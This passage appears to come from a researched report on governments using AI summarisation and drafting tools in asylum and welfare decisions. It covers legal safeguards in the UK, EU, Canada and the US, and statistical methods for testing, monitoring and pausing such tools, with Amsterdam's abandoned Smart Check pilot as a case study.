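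The barristers concede that AI can lawfully assist with asylum decisions if there are proper safeguards and a human decides. They see no breach of the duty to take relevant evidence into account if a caseworker uses an AI summary but also properly considers all the source material. They also doubt that the government's AI Playbook as a whole is directly binding on the Home Office, though they expect courts to use it when judging whether the ministry acted reasonably and fairly.

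The paper found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to read everything, but the minister has since told Parliament that they must. This weakens the argument about ignored evidence, unless someone shows that caseworkers don't follow the instruction.

The instruction does not address the argument about fairness. The barristers contend that applicants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and how it is doing so, and to receive the summary. Applicants are well placed to correct the summary because it restates their own words. The Home Office had already said, in a freedom of information reply quoted in the opinion, that it would not inform applicants, because the summary was an additional aid and caseworkers still had to review the full transcript.

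A court might accept that applicants needn't be shown the AI summary, by comparing it to a caseworker's private notes, which they don't normally see either. The comparison is imperfect, because a caseworker who wrote her own notes has read the transcript and knows what she left out. The barristers support their view with rulings on other failures to disclose material, so a judge would have to decide how far those rulings apply to an AI summary.

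They also rely on the duty of inquiry, which requires a public body to take reasonable steps to inform itself before it acts. In their view, the Home Office had to measure how often both tools were wrong, whether they affected the quality of decisions, whether they were biased and whether alternatives would save as much time. It then had to keep monitoring the tools. The Home Office's checks on 203 live summaries partly meet this requirement. But the department had stopped testing the search tool by August 2026, and the opinion notes that the pilot had measured users' confidence in that tool instead of its accuracy.

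They also warn that decisions could be based on summaries that are inaccurate 9% of the time. This warning applies better to live use than to the pilot, in which specialists removed the inaccurate summaries first.

The barristers argue that the Home Office breaches data protection law if a summary of someone's personal data is inaccurate, if it doesn't tell applicants about the tool, or if it refuses to let them see and correct the output. British law lets the Home Office withhold some of these rights, but only where using them would probably harm immigration control. Correcting the number of times police arrested a man seems unlikely to do that. The claim that any inaccurate summary is a breach seems weaker, because a breach also depends on whether the organisation took reasonable steps to correct errors.

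The equality duty requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes, and other protected groups. The barristers could not be satisfied that the Home Office had met this duty, because it had not published its assessment. This does not establish that the Home Office breached the duty. The barristers cite *Bridges*, a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The court found that the force had breached the duty by failing to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, and it did not accept the manufacturer's commercial secrecy as an excuse.

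The Home Office has refused to describe its tools' training data, saying the data is proprietary. After *Bridges*, that would be a poor reason for not testing the tools. It does not need the training data to compare the tools' summaries of interviews with people from different groups.

The ministry's reply that its pilots came before the Playbook also has limited force. Alsherif and Deen note that the full launches came later, so a court could use the Playbook to judge them without applying it retrospectively.

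### Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. It applies when a federal department uses a system to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. The department must assess the system's impact and publish the results, tell clients before a decision that it involves automation, and give them a meaningful explanation afterwards. At the higher impact levels, a human must make the final decision.

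The immigration department says that generative AI played no role in the decision to refuse Kémy Adé's application. If a model summarised her job duties and the officer relied on the summary, the directive arguably applied, because the application depended on whether those duties matched the experience she claimed. The department could answer that summarising duties is not the same as assessing them. Its AI strategy similarly places summaries in the lowest risk tier.

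If the directive did apply, the disclaimer in Adé's refusal letter came too late to count as notice before the decision. But the directive is government policy, not a statute, and a breach would not automatically invalidate a refusal, so she would probably still do better to challenge the reasons given for hers.

### US federal rules and public employees

A 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets the rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. It classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects, for example on someone's access to government services. The agency must test and monitor such a system, train the people who oversee it, and offer an appeal.

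An agency would struggle to argue that a draft ruling with a recommended outcome is not a principal basis for the decision. A summary could be classified either way, and the agency itself decides which. It can therefore treat a summary as background even when a caseworker reads little else.

The memo does not govern state agencies, which run unemployment insurance and food assistance, so it does not bind Nevada or Colorado. Federal law does require states to have public employees, hired on merit, decide eligibility in these programmes. The requirement protects against political patronage and has limited how much work states can outsource to companies. It would also stop a state from letting a model refuse claims by itself. But it does not specify how carefully employees must decide, so a referee who signed a draft after two minutes could still satisfy it.

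In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a state to give welfare recipients notice of its reasons and a hearing before it stops their benefits. The official must base the decision on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, state the reasons, and identify that evidence. Federal law separately guarantees a fair hearing to people whose unemployment claims a state denies. A ruling that relied on evidence invented by a model would violate these principles, but one that left evidence out would be harder to challenge.

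USCIS regulations generally require the agency to tell immigration applicants about damaging information they don't know of, and let them reply, before it refuses an application because of that information. If a draft introduced a false statement, the applicant could argue that this rule covered it. But the rule wouldn't require USCIS to disclose that a summary had omitted a favourable fact.

### What applicants can use

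The main options differ in how much an applicant has to know about the tool:

| | Notice of AI | Reasons | Correction | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | For high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Written reasons for asylum refusals; an explanation of a high-risk system's role from December 2027 | Rights to see and correct personal data now | A court or tribunal |
| UK | Disputed for tools that only assist | The refusal letter | Rights to see and correct personal data, with an immigration exemption | A tribunal, for most asylum refusals |
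| Canada | Before the decision, if the directive applies | An explanation under the directive; officers' notes with most permanent residence refusals | A privacy request or a request to reconsider | Often judicial review |
| US state benefits | No general federal rule | Notice of the reasons | Evidence at a hearing | A hearing, then limited review |

The asylum applicant in Britain could ask for a copy of any AI summary of his interview. He should ask soon after the interview if he can, because the Home Office normally has a month to answer, while the usual deadline for an asylum appeal has been 14 days. He could then point out the invented arrest before the caseworker decides. If he learns of the error only after a refusal, he can still give the tribunal the correct account, without having to prove that a model caused it.

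In the EU, an asylum applicant can also comment on factual mistakes in the official record of the interview. Johari points out that the EU's asylum procedures regulation does not require authorities to disclose their use of AI. If an authority used a model to write the official record, the applicant could correct it under the ordinary procedure. If the model produced a separate summary for the caseworker, the applicant might have to make a data protection request for a document he didn't know existed.

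The worker in Nevada gets her best chance to present evidence at the hearing, before the model drafts the ruling. She first sees the model's account of her case in the signed ruling, when her rights of appeal are narrower.

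## How to test and monitor a drafting tool

Rights to notice, correction and appeal protect an applicant only after somebody spots an error in her case. An agency has to test its drafting tool and keep checking it to find the errors that no applicant would report.

Suppose an agency decides 60,000 disability benefit claims a year and refuses 15,000 of them. Its caseworkers get about 10% of decisions wrong. It has bought a language model tool that summarises each claimant's papers and drafts a decision with reasons for a caseworker to check and sign. All the figures for this agency are invented, but the same calculations would work for a real one.

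### Closed cases

The agency first tests the tool on closed cases, where a bad draft can't cost anyone money. It picks 385 of last year's claims at random and runs the tool on each file as it stood just before the decision. It has to remove the decision letter and any appeal ruling, or the tool could copy the answer. A tool that looks up past rulings, as Nevada's does, needs extra care because the ruling on the test case may be in its database.

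The agency should test the tool against new decisions on past claims, because some of the original decisions were wrong. Two experienced caseworkers should decide each claim again from the full file, separately and without seeing the draft, and a third should settle any disagreements. The agency should record how often the first two disagree. If they differ on 12% of claims, a tool that differs from one of them on 12% agrees with that caseworker as often as a colleague does.

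If the tool gets 10% of the 385 claims wrong, its true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. A vendor who produces 50 drafts without an error has shown only that the true share of drafts with errors is probably below 6%.

Agencies should run each file through the tool several times, because the output varies. Illingworth reconstructed the Home Office's unpublished prompt and ran it a hundred times to see how the summary changed. The Home Office could do the same with the real prompt.

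This test evaluates the drafts but not what caseworkers do with them. It may also make the tool look better than it would on live cases, because a closed file is usually more complete. Before closing it, the caseworker will already have chased missing documents, such as a hospital letter.

### A randomised trial

The agency then needs to know whether caseworkers make better decisions with the tool than without it. It randomly assigns claims to be decided with or without a draft, and markers judge the signed decisions without knowing which ones involved a draft. Each caseworker can alternate between working with and without drafts, as in Colorado. If the trial uses closed cases, the agency can also plant errors in some drafts and measure how often caseworkers catch them.

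Blind marking takes some work, because markers can often recognise a language model's phrasing. The agency can put every decision into the same template and, after the marking, ask the markers to guess which ones began as the tool's drafts. If they guess far better than chance, the marking wasn't blind.

The number of claims required depends on how small a change the agency wants to detect. A standard formula for each group is:

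n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the share of wrong decisions without the tool, p₂ is the share with it, and p̄ is the average of the two. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, the chance of a false alarm if the tool makes no difference. The value 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size.

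| Wrong without the tool | Wrong with the tool | Claims needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 10% | 15% | 686 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,841 |

If the error rate rose from 10% to 12%, this agency would make another 1,200 wrong decisions a year, and a trial with 686 claims in each group would probably not detect the rise.

The formula also assumes that claims are independent, but claims decided by the same caseworker are not, because a careless caseworker makes many of the mistakes. If each caseworker works in only one group, the agency should multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per caseworker and ρ measures how similar one caseworker's results are to each other. With 20 claims per caseworker and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each group needs about 1,338 claims and 67 caseworkers instead of 35. Having each caseworker alternate between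 groups removes much of this increase.

The Home Office's summary pilot was far smaller, with 334 cases in one group and 95 in the other. Even if assessors had scored every case, the rate of wrong decisions would have had to rise from 10% to about 22% for the pilot to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Norris told Parliament that the Cabinet Office had reviewed and agreed the evaluation methods, but that doesn't make the sample large enough to detect a smaller rise reliably.

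A trial that finds no significant difference in errors is a weak reason to launch a tool. The agency should decide beforehand how large an increase in errors it would refuse to accept, then run a trial big enough to rule that out. If the tool makes no difference to the error rate, a trial needs 566 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of five percentage points, and 1,570 to have the same chance of ruling out a rise of three. Both figures are before any allowance for claims that share a caseworker.

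A trial still can't reproduce an ordinary working day with a backlog of cases. Magesh and colleagues conclude that trials like theirs need a follow-up during real use, and they recommend introducing tools in steps instead of deciding once whether to adopt or reject them.

### A limited launch, and why Amsterdam stopped

For the limited launch, the agency gives the tool to a randomly chosen third of its caseworkers. The agency can then measure what it couldn't learn from closed cases, such as how long claimants wait for their money and whether reviewers check less carefully when work piles up.

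Amsterdam abandoned a welfare tool called Smart Check at the testing stage. The tool gave each benefit application a risk score, based on 15 characteristics such as the applicant's assets and earlier claims, and flagged high-scoring applications for investigation. It was not a language model and did not draft anything. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of faulty applications.

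Amsterdam first tested its welfare fraud model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged files, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than citizens. The developers adjusted the weights of the training cases, and most of that gap disappeared. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that internal tests also suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

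In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

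The developers probably caused some of the excess flags by setting the threshold too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A drafting tool could go wrong in a similar way if an agency tested it mainly on disputed claims and then used it mostly on simple ones.

Nobody has explained the reversed bias. The project team wanted about 12 more months to work on the model, but the city was right to stop, because continuing without an explanation would have meant experimenting on people who needed the money.

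The accounts differ on whether the pilot had a control. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If so, the city gave up the most useful comparison just when the results began to matter.

Amsterdam had also followed official guidance. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, cites the national Court of Audit's framework, a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment. It also states that the model treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff did. The live pilot contradicted both claims, but they were still in the entry in September 2025, two years after the model was last used. An agency can use an audit framework to decide what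 to examine, but it still has to get the results from live cases.

### What a sample of live drafts can tell the agency

Once every caseworker has the tool, the agency needs a permanent check on finished cases. Magesh and colleagues note that the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has recommended that agencies with large caseloads consider using AI to help quality staff find possible errors. The Conference also recommends asking adjudicators what they think of such systems. Both would help, but an AI checker finds only the kinds of error it can detect, and adjudicators can report only what they notice. Reviewing a random sample of finished cases avoids both limits, provided that the reviewers are good at finding errors.

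The Home Office's check of 203 live summaries shows how much the result depends on the counting:

| What counts as a failure | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the first review (45 of 203) | 22% | 17% to 28% |
| Failed the second review (30 of 203) | 15% | 11% to 20% |
| Failed the first review, leaving out the 19 unexplained results (45 of 184) | 24% | 19% to 31% |

These are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples better than the simplest textbook formula. They account only for chance variation in which summaries were picked, and only if the specialists picked them at random. They don't account for specialists who mark too harshly or too leniently.

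The ministry could also review a random sample of the other 147 summaries a second time to estimate how many faulty ones the 15% figure leaves out. If 5% of the sample failed, the estimated share of faulty summaries would rise to about 18%.

Specialists checked 203 summaries, which is too few to find rare but dangerous errors or to compare groups of applicants. This is a stronger criticism than Open Rights Group's objection that they checked only 0.3% of the summaries, because a sample's precision depends almost entirely on how many summaries are in it. A random sample of 203 gives nearly the same confidence interval whether the tool wrote 20,000 summaries or 70,000.

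### Refusals, omissions and groups

The agency in the example can check 400 decisions a quarter. A simple random sample would contain about 100 refusals and 300 grants. Since a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful grant, the agency checks 300 refusals and 100 grants instead. If about 16% of refusals are wrong, this narrows the margin of error on the estimated error rate for refusals from roughly seven percentage points to four.

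An agency that oversamples refusals has to correct for this when it reports an overall error rate. Suppose markers find errors in 48 of 300 refusals (16%) and 8 of 100 grants (8%). The raw error rate is 56 out of 400, or 14%. But if refusals make up only a quarter of all decisions, the estimated overall rate is 0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 8% = 10%. Publishing the 14% would cause needless alarm, and an agency that compared it with an earlier overall rate of 10% would wrongly conclude that the tool had increased errors.

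To find omissions, the marker has to read the whole file before she opens the draft. She lists the facts that matter, such as a hospital letter about two falls in the shower, and then looks for each one in the draft. She should also record whether a missing fact could have changed the outcome, because a simple count gives a missing middle name the same weight as a missing diagnosis. Medicine has the same problem with summaries of consultations, and *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) proposes assessing safety as well as the rate of invented content. Reading full files is slow, so the agency might do it for a random 100 of the 400.

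A tool can have a low overall error rate and still fail people who speak little English. If 4% of claimants need an interpreter, a random sample of 400 cases will include about 16 of them. Even if markers find no errors in those 16 cases, the true error rate for that group could be as high as one in five, so the agency has to sample extra cases from small groups. It has to do the same for disabled claimants and break the results down, at least broadly, by type of disability, since a tool that handles back injuries well may do badly with a claimant whose memory problems make her account disjointed.

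The Home Office compared outcomes for the most common nationality in its summary pilot and found no significant difference, but conceded the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. In its evaluation, it recommended continuous monitoring in any wider launch to make sure the tool's effects did not differ between types of case. Open Rights Group has also asked how the pilot's inaccurate summaries were distributed by nationality and language.

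Testing many groups produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant when nothing is wrong. After a surprising result, testers should draw a second, larger sample from that group before anyone announces a cause.

The agency also has to choose how to measure unequal treatment. Among people who did not merit investigation, Amsterdam's first model flagged 44% of those without Dutch citizenship and 26% of those with it. But 40% of the Dutch citizens it flagged did not merit investigation, compared with 33% of the others it flagged. So the model looked biased against either group, depending on the measure. For a tool that drafts benefit decisions, the most useful measure is probably the share of eligible people in each group whom the agency refuses, because that is the harm a claimant feels. The agency should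 commit to a measure before it sees the results.

### Why appeal results arrive too late

An agency can test a drafting tool against appeal rulings, which an independent judge has already made, but these cover only some of the errors. Many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. They may be ill, believe the letter, or find another way to get by. People whose claims are wrongly granted have no reason to complain, so those errors seldom reach a tribunal. Unemployment insurance is a partial exception, because a former employer can appeal a grant.

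At the example agency, 16% of the 15,000 refusals each year are wrong, which affects 2,400 people. If a fifth of them appeal and three-quarters of those win, the agency sees 360 reversals and never learns about the other 2,040 mistakes.

Reversals on appeal can even fall when wrongful refusals rise. Suppose the tool raises wrongful refusals to 3,300 but also writes such convincing letters that only 14% of the people wrongly refused appeal. If three-quarters of those appeals succeed, as before, reversals fall to about 346, and a manager who tracked only reversals would report that the tool was working.

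Appeal results also arrive slowly. If an appeal takes nine months, the agency will have signed another 45,000 decisions before it learns what happened to the first ones. Some reversals result from new evidence and don't prove that the caseworker or the tool made a mistake. Appeals are more useful for finding specific faults. Whenever a claimant wins, somebody should check whether the draft contained the error and, if it did, search for other drafts with the same fault.

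### A rule for stopping

The agency should write its stopping rule before launch, because staff may be reluctant to pause a tool they have already called a success. For example, it could commit to pausing the tool if markers find 61 or more wrong decisions among the 300 refusals they check in a quarter. If the true error rate is still 16%, this rule gives a false alarm in about 3% of quarters. If the rate has risen to 22%, the rule has about a 78% chance of detecting the rise in the first quarter and about a 95% chance within two quarters.

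Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is a little over one in four. That seems acceptable, because a needless pause wastes some staff time, while a missed rise means several hundred people lose their benefits. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real problems.

Some events should lead the agency to pause the tool without waiting for statistics. If a draft invents a criminal conviction and the caseworker signs it, the agency should find out why before using the tool again. The agency should also retest the tool on the closed cases whenever the model or its standing instructions change. This is quick if the agency has kept its 385 files and their agreed answers, but it also needs some new cases so that the developers don't tune the tool to the old ones.

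The rule must also cover what happens after the tool is paused. The agency needs enough trained staff to decide cases without drafts, and a plan for reopening decisions that the fault may have affected. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both of its asylum tools and help the applicants affected.

Returning to the old method can bring back its problems. Amsterdam's own analysis had found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and the city returned to that process when it stopped the pilot. It has not held its caseworkers to the standard it applied to the model. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center article.

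### Letting the claimant check the summary

Asking the claimant is often the cheapest and best way to find omissions. The agency can tell her that it has used AI, send her the summary and give her ten days to correct it before anyone decides the claim. If the summary leaves out her two falls, she can point to the hospital letter then instead of on appeal.

Notice alone is much less useful than letting the person check the summary of her case. She needs to see the text in a language and format she can use, and to be able to reply by phone. The agency must not treat an unanswered summary as confirmed. That would repeat part of the mistake of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against people who never received its letters.

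If an agency worries that claimants will improve their stories when they reply to the summary, it can keep the original form or transcript as the evidence and treat a reply as a correction only where the summary differs from that record. The caseworker can weigh anything else a claimant adds as new evidence, as at any other time.

The corrections are also useful data, though the people who reply will tend to be those with time, confidence or a good adviser. To get a more representative figure, the agency could have an independent adviser phone 200 randomly chosen claimants and go through the summary with each.

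### Keeping the drafts

For every claim, the agency should store the documents the tool received, its instructions and model version, its original draft, and the signed decision. Comparing the draft with the signed decision shows what the caseworker changed. With such a record, Canada's immigration department could probably establish how a mention of robot panels got into Kémy Adé's refusal.

If a standing instruction turns out to have been faulty for three months, the agency can use the record to list everyone whose draft the instruction affected. However, the record can't prove that a caseworker read the file.

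The agency must also be able to search the records it keeps. Illingworth reports that the Home Office refused five of ten freedom of information requests about its asylum tools because answering them would cost too much. Medical and asylum records are sensitive, so old drafts need a deletion date and the same protection as the case file. The deletion date should fall well after the last chance to appeal.

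### Cost and delay

Agencies fairly object that testing and monitoring take experienced staff away from a backlog. Colorado's department had to lend caseworkers and quality reviewers to its trial, and Magesh and colleagues acknowledge "a real cost". They also mention that one influential experiment on algorithm-assisted decisions involved a single judge, so the trial, with eight caseworkers, was not small by the field's standards.

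Testing takes little staff time compared with what agencies expect to save. Suppose the example agency runs a trial with 686 claims in each group, and two markers each spend half an hour on every decision. That takes 1,372 hours. Checking 400 decisions a quarter at an hour each takes another 1,600 hours a year. If the tool saves 20 minutes on each of 60,000 claims, it frees 20,000 hours a year, so testing uses about 15% of the time saved in the first year and 8% after that. If it saves four seconds a claim, the average in Colorado, it frees only 67 hours a year, and the trial will have shown that the tool wasn't worth buying.

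A small agency with 3,000 claims a year can't run a trial of this size alone. It could pool cases with other agencies that use the same product, or at least ask the vendor for results from a trial elsewhere and then check its own drafts.

Delay is a more serious objection to testing when people are waiting for money. If a tool speeds up decisions, every month of testing leaves some claimants worse off. But the agency can run the closed-case test while it trains its staff. Few agencies can give a new system to everyone in the same week, so choosing at random who gets it first adds almost no delay. The Home Office has argued that its tools are too early in their deployment for an independent audit, but auditors need to start early to find a fault before it affects many people.

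Allowing ten days to check the summary delays payment, which is hard on somebody who can't pay her rent. The agency can limit the check to claims that are heading for a refusal or a reduced award, and pay the others at once. At the example agency, about three-quarters of claimants would then avoid the wait. For a claimant whose summary left out the hospital letter, ten days is still much shorter than a nine-month appeal.
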